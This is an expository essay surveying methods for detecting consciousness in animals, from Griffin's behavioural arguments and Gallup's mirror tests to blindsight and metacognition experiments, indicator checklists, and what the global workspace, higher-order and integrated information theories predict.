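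Experiments on people give some support to versatility as a sign of consciousness. Crump and Birch (2022), in *The Interplay of Neural and Behavioural Evidence*, describe research on masked stimuli, which appear so briefly before another display that people do not consciously see them. A masked signal can stop someone from making a movement, but a review by Ansorge and colleagues found that such signals influence only a limited range of prepared responses. The reviewers suggested that people need conscious processing to form new plans. If so, versatility is a reasonable marker of consciousness in people. Applying it to crows also requires assuming that crows use conscious and unconscious processes for similar tasks.

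Griffin did not accept that rigid behaviour shows a lack of awareness. In an obituary, Gould (2004) recalled Griffin's argument that people are aware of coughing and vomiting, although both are automatic. A spider that spins its web by instinct might likewise be aware of spinning it.

Griffin's definition was neutral between species, because it concerned experience and named no behaviour or brain part that an animal must have. His rules of evidence were less neutral, because they counted versatile behaviour in favour of awareness but did not count automatic behaviour against it. Hardly any observation could therefore make awareness less likely. He also found it easy to put into words the thoughts a wild animal might have, such as a rabbit's expectation that a briar patch will keep a pursuer from catching it, and he remarked that anyone familiar with animals could add more examples. They could,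 but the examples would be just as easy to think of if rabbits ran into briar patches without thinking anything.

Griffin saw the same problem in other people's definitions. The philosopher Anthony Kenny had proposed that to have a mind is to be able to acquire the use of symbols that get their meaning from one's own activity. Griffin pointed out that honeybees meet this definition. A forager's dance indicates the direction and distance of food to other bees, and it gets that meaning from her own activity. To exclude bees, a philosopher would have to add that only a thinking creature can use a symbol, which assumes the answer. Griffin's own question is still debated, and a 2026 issue of Comparative Cognition & Behavior Reviews includes a group of sceptical papers on it.

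### Chimpanzees at the mirror

The American psychologist Gordon Gallup had by then devised a mirror test for self-awareness, which is narrower than experience. In *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977), he distinguished having an experience from being aware of having it. A creature aware of its experiences can turn its attention on itself as well as on the world, and he called this self-awareness. The psychologist Seymour Epstein had recently argued that practically all definitions of the self-concept either were circular or lacked a meaningful referent. Gallup thought that recognising oneself in a mirror could give self-awareness "empirical and operational substance".

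In the experiment, first published in 1970, he put wild-born young chimpanzees one at a time in a small cage with a full-length mirror for ten days. At first they bobbed, called and made threats, as they would toward a strange chimpanzee. After two or three days they began to use the mirror to look at themselves. They groomed parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see, picked food from between their teeth, blew bubbles and made faces.

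Gallup was convinced by this but expected others would not be, so he added a stricter test. He anaesthetised each chimpanzee and painted the top of one eyebrow ridge and the upper half of the opposite ear with a red dye. The dye had no smell, and he had checked on his own skin that he could not feel it. After the animals recovered, he counted how often they touched the marks without a mirror. With the mirror back, they touched the marks more than 25 times as often. Some then looked at their fingers or sniffed them.

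According to Griffin, four chimpanzees had this experience of mirrors and two others did not. The two without it never touched the marks and treated their reflection as another animal. Critics suggested much later that the chimpanzees touched their faces more in the second phase because the anaesthetic had worn off a little further. The behaviour of the inexperienced pair helps answer this objection, because they were recovering from an anaesthetic too, but two animals are not many.

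Gallup gave rhesus monkeys and two other kinds of macaque up to 21 days with a mirror and saw no sign that they recognised themselves. Other researchers gave olive baboons as much as 250 hours and tried to teach one with raisins, but the baboons also failed. So did a crab-eating macaque that had more than 2,400 hours over five months. A monkey that sees food or a person reflected can learn to turn round and look at the real thing, so the difficulty was not with mirrors as such. Gallup concluded that monkeys may lack a sufficiently developed concept of self, but he allowed that they might still be conscious of the world and that a less demanding test might find some self-awareness in them.

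Chimpanzees' success depended on how they had grown up. Gallup and his colleagues found that wild-born chimpanzees touched their marks 13.5 times as often as those reared in isolation, which stared at the mirror throughout but never used it to examine themselves. In a later study of three isolated chimpanzees, two lived together for three months and then showed the first signs of self-recognition, while the third stayed alone and did not. Gallup took this as support for the theory that people form a concept of themselves by learning how others see them. He admitted that isolation might instead have harmed the animals' ability to learn.

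Later results do not follow the family tree closely. Orangutans pass the mark test, and bonobos explore themselves in mirrors as chimpanzees do. *Self-recognition in chimpanzees and orangutans, but not gorillas* describes a control for whether gorillas were motivated to touch marks. The gorillas still showed no sign of understanding what they could learn about themselves from the mirror. Gallup and Anderson later found mostly negative studies of gorillas and one claim of success. Beyond the apes, ScienceAlert lists Asian elephants, Eurasian magpies, bottlenose dolphins and orcas among the species that react to the mark, while cats and dogs do not.

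Dolphins could not take the mark test as Gallup had designed it, because they have no hands to touch a mark with. Nautilus' *What Do Animals See in a Mirror* reports that Lori Marino and Diana Reiss watched two dolphins use a mirror in the early 1990s but took another decade to complete a mark test, mainly for this reason. In the version published in 2001, they recorded whether a marked dolphin went to the mirror and turned the marked part of its body towards it. Like a maze adapted for crabs, this version was fairer to the animal but harder to compare with the original.

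The most surprising species to pass is the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. In a study published in 2019, Masanori Kohda and colleagues injected a brown mark under the skin of the throat, where a wrasse can see it only in a mirror. Three of four marked fish scraped their throats on the bottom of the tank after looking in the mirror, but not when there was no mirror or the mark was colourless. In later tests wrasse scraped at brown marks, probably because they look like parasites, but ignored blue and green ones, so the species would have failed a test that used only blue dye.

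The wrasse show how much the mirror test depends on what an animal cares about. The test also requires good eyesight, so a dog, which identifies others largely by smell, is at a disadvantage. And an animal might be aware of itself in ways that a mirror does not reveal. Griffin mentioned an experiment in which rats learned to respond to a signal differently according to what they had been doing when it came. The rats must have kept track of their own actions, which is a modest kind of self-awareness. Bard, Todd and colleagues observe in *Self-awareness in human and chimpanzee infants* that psychologists who study children adopted different assumptions from those who followed Gallup, although both groups mark a face and bring out a mirror, so the people who use the test do not all agree on what it measures.

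Gallup's definition excluded every creature that has experiences but no concept of itself, before he had tested any animal. That is reasonable in a definition of self-awareness but would be a serious mistake in a definition of consciousness. Human infants do not begin to recognise themselves until they are approaching two, yet hardly anyone doubts that one-year-olds feel pain.

### Blindsight and the monkeys' "blank" response

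Researchers usually find out what a person has seen by asking. An animal can be trained to give a signal instead, and studies of brain damage suggested how good such a signal might be as evidence of what the animal has seen.

In the 1960s the Cambridge psychologist Larry Weiskrantz removed the primary visual cortex, a region at the back of the brain that receives most of the signals from the eyes, from a monkey named Helen. A year later she appeared to be completely blind. Humphrey, then his student, knew that a second and much older pathway runs from the eye to the midbrain, and that frogs see with it. While Weiskrantz was away at a conference, Humphrey sat with Helen and offered her treats for any attempt to use her eyes. Within hours she was reaching for pieces of apple. Seven years later she could run around a complicated arena, avoiding obstacles and picking up peanuts from the floor.

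People with similar damage say they see nothing in the affected part of their visual field, but if an experimenter insists that they guess, they do far better than chance. *Unconscious knowledge* describes patients who can tell an X from an O, judge the slope of a line and point to an object's position. Some report no awareness of these things, while others have a feeling that is not like seeing. Patients have also grasped objects or walked around obstacles they said they could not see. Weiskrantz and his colleagues named this ability blindsight.

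Helen might therefore have seen her peanuts, or she might have picked them up without visual experience, as a blindsight patient would. In 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig published an experiment meant to distinguish between these possibilities. They used macaques that had lost the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain, which impairs vision in the opposite half of the visual field. *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* (Allen-Hermanson, 2010) describes in detail the two tasks the monkeys performed.

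In the localisation task, a monkey touched a square in the middle of a screen. A light then flashed briefly in one of the four corners, and the monkey earned a reward by touching where the light had been. The monkeys were right more than 90 per cent of the time, even when the light fell in the impaired half of the visual field. In the detection task, some trials had no light, and on those the monkey had to touch a large white square that meant "blank". When a light appeared in the impaired half, monkeys that could locate such lights in the first task touched the white square. According to the abstract of *Visual Detection in Monkeys with Blindsight (1997)*, all three monkeys in a follow-up study responded the same way to a light bright enough for normal detection.

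Cowey and Stoerig concluded that the monkeys, like the patients, had no experience of lights that they could locate. Kelly and Mole (2006), in *On The Demonstration of Blindsight in Monkeys*, objected that this follows only if lights the monkeys failed to see in the detection task also went unseen in the locating task. To locate a light, a monkey only has to touch what flashes. In the detection task it must also remember what to do if nothing flashes, and a heavier load on memory can narrow attention. People who are concentrating hard can fail to notice conspicuous things. So the monkeys might have consciously seen the lights in the locating task but missed them in the detection task.

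Allen-Hermanson accepted that the experiment had this flaw but doubted the alternative explanation, since a deficit in working memory is unlikely to arise in the primary visual cortex. He was also puzzled that the monkeys reliably did not touch the light in the detection task, where doing so would still have earned a reward. If blindsight was the right explanation, they had shown that they could touch the light without seeing it. He proposed that experimenters should get both responses to the same light, much as a patient can say "I see nothing" and point to the right place.

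There was also a statistical problem. A monkey may respond "blank" because it detected nothing or because it is cautious and responds "light" only when it is sure. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity from caution. In a detection task the usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where "hits" is the proportion of lights that the animal reports, "false alarms" is the proportion of blank trials on which it reports a light, and z converts each proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. To take invented figures, a cautious monkey that reports 50 per cent of the lights, with 2 per cent false alarms, has a d′ of about 2.05. A bolder one that reports 84 per cent, with 15 per cent false alarms, has a d′ of about 2.03. They are almost equally sensitive, although one misses half the lights.

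Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, used measures of this kind with two macaques, which responded with eye movements. The lights were identical in the two tasks. In the impaired half of the visual field, the monkeys were significantly more sensitive when they had to choose a light's location than when they had to indicate whether there was a light. In the normal half, with lights faint enough to be hard to see, there was no such difference. These results rule out caution as the explanation. They also count against the idea that the detection task is simply harder, since that should have lowered sensitivity in both halves. They do not exclude a problem of attention that affects only the impaired half.

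Crump and Birch note that a sceptic need not accept that touching the white square reports an experience. The sceptic could see it as one more trained behaviour, which unconscious vision guides through a different route. Crump and Birch are strongly inclined to think that monkeys are conscious, but they argue that this evidence suggests only that, if monkeys do have conscious vision, it depends on the same brain region as it does in people.

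The method assumes from the start that monkeys are conscious. It defines a conscious perception as one that the animal can report, and a "blank" response can mean "I saw nothing" only if a "light" response means "I saw something". An animal with no experience could show the same difference between tasks if two unconscious systems controlled its two responses. The definition also excludes anything an animal feels but cannot learn to signal. Within those limits, the experiment compares two kinds of processing in one brain, which tests of versatile behaviour and mirror tests cannot do. Researchers have since extended the approach beyond primates, most recently to mice in *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision*.

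### The option to decline

In 1995 J. David Smith and his colleagues gave a bottlenose dolphin called Natua a way to say something like "I don't know" when he was unsure. *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) describes the experiment. Natua heard a high tone of 2,100 Hz on half the trials and a lower one, between 1,200 and 2,099 Hz, on the rest. He touched one response for "high" and another for "low". A third response let him skip the trial and go on to an easy one.

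Natua could tell the tones apart down to a difference of about 20 Hz. He used the third response mostly for tones near 2,085 Hz, where he was most likely to be wrong. On some trials he also swam slowly, waggled his head or moved his jaw. Observers who did not know the pitch rated these behaviours, and their ratings of his hesitation rose and fell with his use of the third response. His behaviour reminded Smith and his colleagues of Tolman's rats hesitating at a junction. Rhesus monkeys that judged how densely dots filled a box on a screen also declined mainly the difficult trials.

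In these studies, consciousness means awareness of one's own mental states. Psychologists call the monitoring and control of one's own thinking metacognition. In people it often goes with conscious doubt, so Smith hoped it might help researchers study consciousness in animals.

Many of his colleagues thought that simpler learning could explain the results. Animals make mistakes on tones near the threshold, and mistakes earn no reward. An animal could therefore learn to avoid those tones, as it might learn to avoid a bad food, by choosing the third response. Several researchers built mathematical models of this idea. In these models, each response has a strength at every pitch, which changes after each reward or failure. Near the threshold, "high" and "low" both become weak, leaving the third response as the strongest. The models reproduced the animals' choices without representing doubt.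 Crystal and Foote were among those who concluded, in *Metacognition in Animals* (2009), that low-level mechanisms were enough to explain the existing data.

Smith and colleagues reply that a tone at the threshold is not a distinct stimulus that an animal could learn to avoid. The tones that Natua declined most often differed from the high tone by a small fraction of a semitone, and he heard successive tones about a minute apart. Smith and colleagues compare him to someone in the shower who wonders whether the phone is ringing, but does not recognise a special kind of sound between ringing and silence. They also point out that the models would fit the choices of a person who was clearly thinking about what he knew. That is a good reason not to treat a model's success as proof that an animal lacks metacognition, but it also means that the pattern of choices alone cannot show that the animal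 has it.

In 2001, Robert Hampton published a memory test that did not use a difficult stimulus. Two rhesus monkeys each saw a picture on a screen, waited, and then chose between two symbols. One led to a test in which the monkey had to pick the picture out of a set of four to earn a favourite food. The other led to a less attractive food and no test. On some trials, the monkeys had to take the test. Both monkeys did better on the tests they chose than on those they had to take, as a monkey should if it knows whether it remembers and declines the test when it has forgotten.

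The monkeys usually accepted the test after 15 to 30 seconds. After two to four minutes, one of them always declined. To check whether it had simply learned to decline after a long wait, Hampton included occasional trials with the usual wait but no picture at the start, so there was nothing to remember. On these trials, one monkey declined every time, and the other declined much more often than usual. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* adds that the monkeys remained accurate after long delays when they had chosen to take the test. The length of the wait therefore cannot have been their only guide.

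Other designs gave similar results. The same paper describes one in which Kornell, Son and Terrace showed rhesus monkeys six pictures, had them pick out the one that reappeared among nine, and then let them bet on their answer. A high bet brought a large reward or nothing, and a low bet brought a small reward either way. The monkeys bet high more often after correct answers than after errors. The 2024 review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports strong evidence that rhesus monkeys accurately monitor some of their memories. Pigeons given an earlier version of the memory test had produced inconclusive results.

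Smith and colleagues think that the dispute over associative learning has largely ended, and that most researchers now accept some metacognition in some animals. Hampton (2019) is more cautious, writing that monkeys are "sometimes metacognitive" and that some of their performance seems to rest on introspection. His own experiment can still be interpreted in two ways. The monkeys must have responded to something inside them, presumably the strength of a memory. One can describe this as knowing that one remembers, or as a learned response to a weak memory, which differs from a learned response to a faint tone only in where the stimulus is. More trials of the same kind would not decide between these descriptions, because both predict that the monkeys will decline the test when the memory is weak.

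Neither description settles whether the monkeys felt unsure. Hampton claimed only that their memory works in an important respect like conscious memory in people, and he thought it was probably impossible to document its subjective side in animals that cannot speak. An animal that sees, tastes and suffers but cannot judge its own memory would decline memory tests at random. Under the definition, it would count as lacking this kind of awareness, but the test would not show whether it felt anything.

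## Checklists drawn from human consciousness, 2005 to 2019

### Properties that accompany consciousness in people

Trained reports work only with animals that can learn to give them. In *Criteria for consciousness in humans and other mammals* (2005), Seth, Baars and Edelman suggested looking at brains as well. They accepted the ability to report events accurately as the standard sign of consciousness in people, but also listed other widely recognised properties of human consciousness that researchers could look for in other animals.

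The basic items concern the brain. When a person is awake, the electrical activity of the cortex is fast, irregular and low in voltage, whereas in deep sleep it forms large, slow waves. Consciousness also depends on the cortex exchanging signals with the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and conscious perception involves activity across much of this system. Other mammals have these features, and Seth and colleagues concluded that consciousness is a major biological adaptation in mammals.

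More than a dozen further properties mostly describe experience itself or its effects. For example, people experience one coherent scene at a time, and the scene stays stable while their eyes move. They also learn more easily about things they are conscious of. An experimenter can look for signs of some of these properties in a rat, but not for signs that experience belongs to a subject.

The list drew partly on existing theories of consciousness, as Pennartz and colleagues note. A companion paper, *Neural Darwinism and consciousness*, used 16 such properties to check the theory that consciousness arises from signals passing back and forth between the cortex and thalamus. Because the list includes this system, a theory about the system will tend to do well against it.

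The brain items are also weaker evidence about animals than they seem. Slow waves help distinguish unconsciousness from consciousness in people, who are already known to have experiences. A rat's brain changes in much the same way when the rat falls asleep, which shows that rats and people share a mechanism for being awake. This makes it more likely that a waking rat feels something, but does not establish it. The inference is fairly strong for mammals because they inherited the mechanism from a common ancestor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence Concerning Animal Consciousness*, only a small minority of current theories treat the parts of the prefrontal cortex that are enlarged in primates as necessary for consciousness.

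The signs of consciousness are imperfect even in people. *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* (Boly, Seth and colleagues, 2013) reviews what happens in the brain when people lose consciousness. Activity in a network of frontal and parietal areas usually falls, but it rises in one phase of a convulsive seizure. Brain scans also suggest that about 20 per cent of patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state can follow an instruction, such as to imagine playing tennis, although they do not move. Yet some patients who respond to instructions at the bedside show no matching activity in the scanner. Because a missing sign can mislead doctors about a person, it is weak evidence that an animal such as an octopus feels nothing.

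Birds and octopuses required a different list because neither has a mammalian neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain. In *Identifying hallmarks of consciousness in non-mammalian species* (2005), Edelman, Baars and Seth looked for brain structures with a shared evolutionary origin, similar patterns of activity, and behaviour that could replace a spoken report. They found a strong case for consciousness in birds but left the question open for cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid.

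This approach accepts a structure that does the same job as the cortex, even if it looks different. That is fairer to birds, but the cortex does many jobs, and choosing the relevant one requires a view about what produces consciousness. In 2009 Edelman told Science News (*Humans wonder, anybody home?*) that most neuroscientists now linked consciousness to the complexity of a nervous system rather than to a particular architecture. "Complexity" is a looser standard than "cortex and thalamus", and researchers can measure it in many ways.

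### The Cambridge Declaration

In July 2012 a group of neuroscientists at a conference in Cambridge issued the *Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness*, a public statement that David Edelman helped edit. Its evidence was a short checklist. The brain networks behind emotion in birds and mammals are more alike than scientists had thought. Some birds have sleep patterns like those of mammals, including the rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep in which people often dream. Magpies had done well in tests of mirror self-recognition, and drugs that alter conscious behaviour in people can disturb animals' behaviour in similar ways.

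The *Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness* (July 2012) concluded that "humans are not unique in possessing the neurological substrates that generate consciousness". It attributed these substrates to all mammals and birds and to many other creatures, including octopuses. A blog post the following month, *Who's conscious?* (2012), objected that the declaration had not specified what the substrates are.

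The objection matters most for the octopus. If "substrates" means the structures that accompany consciousness in people, an octopus lacks the main ones. If it means whatever generates consciousness, saying that an octopus has them assumes that it is conscious. The signatories could point to circuits for attention, sleep and decision-making in invertebrates, but people can pay attention to things they do not consciously see. The declaration is better evidence of what some prominent neuroscientists believed in 2012 than of what octopuses feel. For mammals and birds, it summarised findings that other researchers had reached separately.

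### From features of experience to indicators

In 2019, Pennartz and colleagues tried to explain why their indicators accompany consciousness, rather than only list them, by deriving them from five features of human experience. These include situatedness, the sense of being inside a scene, and richness in qualities, since vision alone includes colour, motion, texture and depth. Another is intentionality, which means that experience is about something other than the brain activity behind it. For example, a person can see fireworks explode although nothing explodes in the brain, which has to infer the causes of the signals it receives.

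The remaining features are integration, meaning that people experience the parts of a scene as one whole, and a combination of change with stability. A drawing of a wire cube can suddenly seem to flip front to back, yet a room appears to stay still while someone looks around it.

They left out language, self-awareness and reflection on one's own mental states. People with massive damage to the frontal lobes may lose much of their ability to judge their own experiences, but they still see and hear consciously. Leaving these abilities out makes the criteria easier for animals to meet, since an animal need not think about its experiences to have them.

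Together, the five features describe the survey that Pennartz and colleagues think serves complex decisions, which cannot be made from a single stimulus. Reflexes and habits do not need such a survey. But an animal heading for distant food has to weigh the effort, the danger and the layout of the ground, and even an otherwise irrelevant rock matters if it blocks the way.

They considered the objection that neurons alone cause behavior and that experience is a by-product with no effect. They replied that an animal without the survey would have to grope its way through life, and that evolution has preserved brain systems that use a great deal of energy and are closely tied to conscious perception.

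Both replies show that the survey is useful, but not that it has to be felt. Mikhalevich found the same gap in the idea that consciousness spreads information through the brain. Pennartz and colleagues describe experience as a survey, so their conclusion that experience has the uses of a survey follows from their description.

### Testing for goal-directed behaviour

Goal-directed behaviour is the indicator with the clearest test. Pennartz and colleagues took their definition from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. An action is goal-directed if the animal represents the result it expects and the action depends on the animal's knowledge that the action causes that result.

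The lever test checks for this by outcome devaluation. A rat that presses for the sake of the food presses less once the food has lost its value, while a rat acting from habit keeps pressing. The experimenter can devalue the food by letting the rat eat as much as it wants before returning it to the lever. Researchers usually deliver no food during this final test, so the rat cannot learn by tasting it that pressing is no longer worthwhile. To press less, it has to combine what it already knows about the lever with how it now values the food.

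Long training turns goal-directed actions into habits, so the same rat can pass the test in its first week and fail it after months of practice. The test therefore classifies actions rather than animals. Mammals use partly different brain structures for the two kinds of action, which is some evidence that the distinction is real and not just a result of how the experimenter scores the presses.

The link to consciousness is less direct. People carry out habits with little awareness of the details, and the brain areas behind goal-directed action overlap with those for modelling the world and for memories that people can consciously recall. Simple conditioning, by contrast, can occur under anaesthesia or during sleep, so Pennartz and colleagues rejected learning in itself as a criterion. Other researchers have proposed a richer set of abilities, called unlimited associative learning. But Dickinson's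 definition does not refer to experience, and Pennartz and colleagues concede that an animal could know what its action causes and what the result is worth without being conscious of either. The test would be more convincing if there were evidence that people can adjust to a devalued result only when they are aware of it.

### The results for rodents and birds

Pennartz and colleagues compared rodents and birds on six indicators. They did not review reptiles, amphibians or invertebrates, partly because detailed evidence was often lacking.

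| Indicator | Proposed link to experience | Rodents | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed behaviour and model-based learning | Complex decisions benefit from a survey of the situation | Good evidence | Less studied; New Caledonian crows make tools in several steps |
| Brain anatomy and physiology | Human experience depends on the cortex and thalamus | Same main parts; similar activity in waking and sleep | Similar connections and sleep, but differently organised tissue |
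| Detection of stimuli, with judgements about them | A judgement may separate seen from unseen stimuli | Detection resembles that of people; only preliminary data on a "not seen" response | Detection well documented; judgements need more controls |
| Episodic memory | People consciously recall events they experienced | Mixed results on what, where and when | Scrub jays remember what they hid, where, and how long ago |
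| Illusions and ambiguous stimuli | The brain interprets what it receives | Mice respond to illusory outlines | Barn owls do too; pigeons alternate between two readings of moving lights |
| Visuospatial behaviour | Experience presents a stable scene | Rats and mice notice when a familiar object has moved | Some parrots, magpies and doves expect a hidden object to still exist |

Rodents and birds scored positively on every indicator, though Pennartz and colleagues wanted more evidence for many entries. Some indicators add considerably more evidence than others.

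Episodic memory seems persuasive as a sign of consciousness because psychologists define it as memory for events that a person can consciously recall and talk about. Because of that definition, they call the jay's ability "episodic-like". A jay that leaves perishable food alone after a long delay knows what it hid, where and when. The definition can't settle whether the jay also relives hiding the food, which is what the researcher wanted to find out.

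Illusions have a similar weakness as a sign of consciousness. In one experiment, researchers stroked a mouse's tail and a fake rubber tail at the same time. When they then grasped the rubber tail, the mouse reacted as though they had grasped its own. Its brain had evidently interpreted what it saw and felt, but brains can interpret signals without producing an experience. Fish also respond to an illusion of motion. Pennartz and colleagues took this as a challenge to the idea that perceiving such an illusion requires a cortex. Someone who doubts that fish are conscious could equally conclude that responding to the illusion does not require consciousness.

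The evidence on visuospatial behaviour is more informative, because it includes animals that have lost part of the brain. Helen, the monkey that could pick up food after losing her visual cortex, kept trying to pick up a piece of black tape stuck to the floor, treating it as new each time she moved away and saw it again. She could find objects but apparently could not keep them in a stable scene. Rats without a cortex easily became trapped on platforms and in alleys. When experimenters touched them on the shoulder or tail, they turned or reared, but not towards the touch.

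These cases suggest what disappears along with the survey and what remains. They would be stronger evidence about consciousness if anyone could confirm that Helen had lost visual experience. In humans, that kind of confirmation comes from patients who say they see nothing, so this indicator also ultimately depends on reports.

Animals' reports can also be unreliable. An animal with a "not seen" button may press it out of habit or because doing so has been well rewarded. Pennartz and colleagues recommend equal rewards for every option and a devaluation test on the report itself. If a rat keeps reporting after the reward has lost its value, the report may be a habit and therefore weak evidence of what the rat saw.

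### A graded score

Pennartz and colleagues wanted to combine the indicators into one graded score, roughly as doctors add up a patient's responses on the Glasgow Coma Scale. They left the points system for later but expected each indicator's weight to differ between species, since brain anatomy should count for more in a rat than in an octopus. Animals that consistently scored well would show what they called "conscious-like behaviour".

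Agreement between indicators is stronger evidence when the indicators are independent. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of six signs is twice as common in conscious species as in other species, and that an animal with even starting odds of being conscious shows all six. If the signs are independent, they multiply the odds by 2⁶, or 64, which makes the probability of consciousness about 98 per cent. If all six reflect one underlying trait, such as a large and flexible brain, they count as a single sign, so the odds only double and the probability is about 67 per cent.

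Some of the signs on these checklists may overlap. *Hallmarks of consciousness*, which describes a similar checklist, reports that brain and sensory features tend to develop together across species, and treats this as a possible guide to a species' level of consciousness. The correlation would also appear if larger brains did more of everything. Nobody knows how often the signs occur together in species that are not conscious. Other researchers have since preferred to give each species a profile rather than a total score.

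Pennartz and colleagues did not think that meeting all their indicators would prove consciousness. For any indicator, they wrote, someone could devise a mechanism that produced the behaviour without experience. This problem is hard to avoid because they chose indicators that observers could check from outside, while only the subject has the experience. They also warned that a conscious animal with a very different brain might not meet the indicators.

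They denied, however, that finding such a mechanism counts against consciousness. Human experience presumably has mechanisms too, so explaining how a jay remembers its food does not show that the jay feels nothing. That seems right, but a mechanism that could run without experience is not evidence that the jay is conscious either, so the weight given to the indicator has to come from evidence about people.

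### Muehlhauser's table

The American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to know which animals are conscious so that it could decide how much to spend on helping animals such as chickens and fish. Muehlhauser (2017), a self-described non-specialist, took up the question in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*. He wrote that for an earlier report on insomnia treatments he had known which studies mattered and could ignore the rest, but that experts on animal consciousness disagreed so much about what counts as evidence that he had to survey many kinds.

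Muehlhauser therefore built a table of "potentially consciousness-indicating features" across groups of animals. These features are uncertain evidence. A high neuron count, for instance, may not indicate consciousness. The human gut has about five times as many neurons as a rat's brain, and would go on managing digestion if someone cut its main connection to the brain, yet few people conclude that the gut is more likely to be conscious than the rat. Behaviour is also hard to interpret. Muehlhauser watched a video of a crab tearing off its own claw and thought it looked nonchalant, then wondered whether this is simply how a crab in agony looks.

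He defined consciousness by pointing to examples, as Schwitzgebel does, and tried to assume as little as possible about its nature. He gave no precise definition, partly because no existing theory satisfied him and partly because he expected the boundary of consciousness to be fuzzy, like that of "life", rather than sharp, like that of "water", which chemists can define as H₂O. If he was right, a precise definition would have imposed a sharp boundary that does not exist in nature and classified some animals arbitrarily.

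Muehlhauser tentatively concluded that mammals, birds and fish are more likely than not to be conscious and that insects are unlikely to be. He called his probabilities "made-up" and could not say what anyone should do based on them. This is a drawback of leaving the definition open. Readers of his table have to decide how much each feature counts, whereas Pennartz and colleagues could at least explain why a missing indicator should lower an animal's score.

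He also assumed functionalism, the view that a mental state depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. Supporters of one leading theory reject that assumption, so his approach was not completely neutral.

### What the main theories look for

Some researchers think that choosing between signs should start from a theory of consciousness. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people with different theories tend to favor different signs. One response is to use "theory-light" methods, which rely on as little theory as possible.

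According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes run unconsciously in the brain at the same time. Information becomes conscious when one of them becomes strong enough to spread its contents through a central network that serves memory, planning and speech. Supporters call this sudden spread "ignition". In animals, they look for ignition and for abilities that need shared information, such as combining information from different senses or holding something in working memory.

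Supporters of higher-order theories think that sharing information is not enough for consciousness. They hold that a mental state is conscious only if the creature in some way represents itself as being in that state. They therefore see possible evidence of consciousness in a monkey that declines a memory test when it has forgotten the picture, but not in a fish that merely avoids a painful place. Critics object that such theories rule out too many animals, but this objection works only if there are already other grounds for thinking those animals conscious. It would be circular to reject the theory because it excludes them and then cite that rejection as evidence that they are conscious.

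Integrated information theory (IIT) leads to a very different search because its supporters identify consciousness with how the parts of a physical system affect one another. They measure the amount of consciousness by Φ (phi), which is roughly the information a whole system generates beyond what its parts generate separately.

In a simple example, two on-off switches swap states at every step. Anyone who sees both switches now can work out both previous states, which is two bits of information. Seeing only one switch reveals nothing about its own previous state, so the parts separately yield zero bits, two fewer than the whole. If each switch instead keeps its own state, the whole still yields two bits, but each part yields one, so the difference is zero. Current versions of the theory use a more complicated calculation, which nobody can carry out for a whole brain.

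On this view, behaviour is at best an indirect sign. An animal could do everything on Pennartz's list and still have little Φ because of how its brain is structured, while some simple devices could have a lot. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that certain mathematical operations of the kind a DVD player performs would score highly. Pennartz and colleagues think this shows that the theory lacks any independent check, since it is hard to see what would count against it if a high score for a DVD player does not. A supporter can reply that ordinary judgements about what is conscious are too narrow and that the theory corrects them. But then the evidence for the theory has to come from people, whose reports can be compared with its predictions.

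### Three verdicts on one crow

Andreas Nieder and his colleagues trained crows to report whether they had seen a faint coloured square. The birds did not know how to respond until a second signal told them, so the researchers could separate brain activity related to seeing from preparation for a movement. At the faintest levels, the crows noticed the square only about half the time.

Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025), in *Conscious birds*, explain that the activity of cells in one part of the crow's forebrain matched the bird's report rather than whether a square was present. The cells fired when the crow reported a square, even on trials without one, and stayed silent when it missed a square that was there. This region serves many of the same functions as the prefrontal cortex in mammals.

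Supporters of the workspace theory can treat this activity as a sign of conscious perception. The pigeon's forebrain also has a few densely connected hubs, including this region, that could serve as a workspace. But in a later experiment, other cells fired when the crow reported that there had been no square. Maldarelli and Güntürkün think this could expand or challenge the theory, since the absence of a stimulus would then trigger something like ignition.

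Supporters of recurrent processing theory, by contrast, hold that a stimulus becomes conscious when later stages of perception send signals back to earlier ones. On this view, feedback within the visual areas would be enough for the crow to see the square, and activity in its frontal region would be involved only in knowing and reporting what it saw. Birds have the necessary connections, but to test the theory, researchers would need to switch the feedback off and find out what the crow can still see.

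For a supporter of IIT, the recordings show only that some cells are involved in the task. Researchers would have to estimate how well the crow's brain integrates information. In people, they do this by sending a magnetic pulse into the brain and measuring the complexity of the electrical response, which is high when people are awake and much lower in deep sleep. Researchers have taken such measurements in rodents but not yet in birds.

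Maldarelli and Güntürkün conclude that birds mostly meet the requirements of the workspace and recurrent processing theories, but that nobody has shown they meet those of IIT. All three conclusions rest on the same recordings. More recordings of the same kind would not make the conclusions agree, but measuring integration in birds might.

The disagreement is sharper for fish. Those who think felt pain requires a cortex, as some higher-order theorists do, deny that fish can feel it. Other theories place the source of experience in the midbrain, which every vertebrate has. The workspace theory is compatible with either view. Stanislas Dehaene, one of its main developers, wrote in 2014 that he would not be surprised if many birds and fish turned out to have a similar workspace. Depending on their theory, researchers can therefore interpret a trout rubbing its wound as evidence of pain or as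 an unconscious response, before anyone has settled what the trout's brain does.

### The theories under test, 2023 to 2026

The largest direct test so far of theories of consciousness in humans produced no winner, so researchers have less reason for confidence when they apply any one theory's signs to animals. Supporters of the workspace theory and of IIT agreed on their predictions in advance, and the Cogitate Consortium recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at images such as faces and letters. It announced its first results in 2023 and published the study in *Nature* in 2025.

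IIT's supporters had predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image, but the researchers did not find this. Workspace supporters had predicted a new burst of activity when the image disappeared, which the researchers mostly did not find either. Some of each side's other predictions held. Also in 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience.

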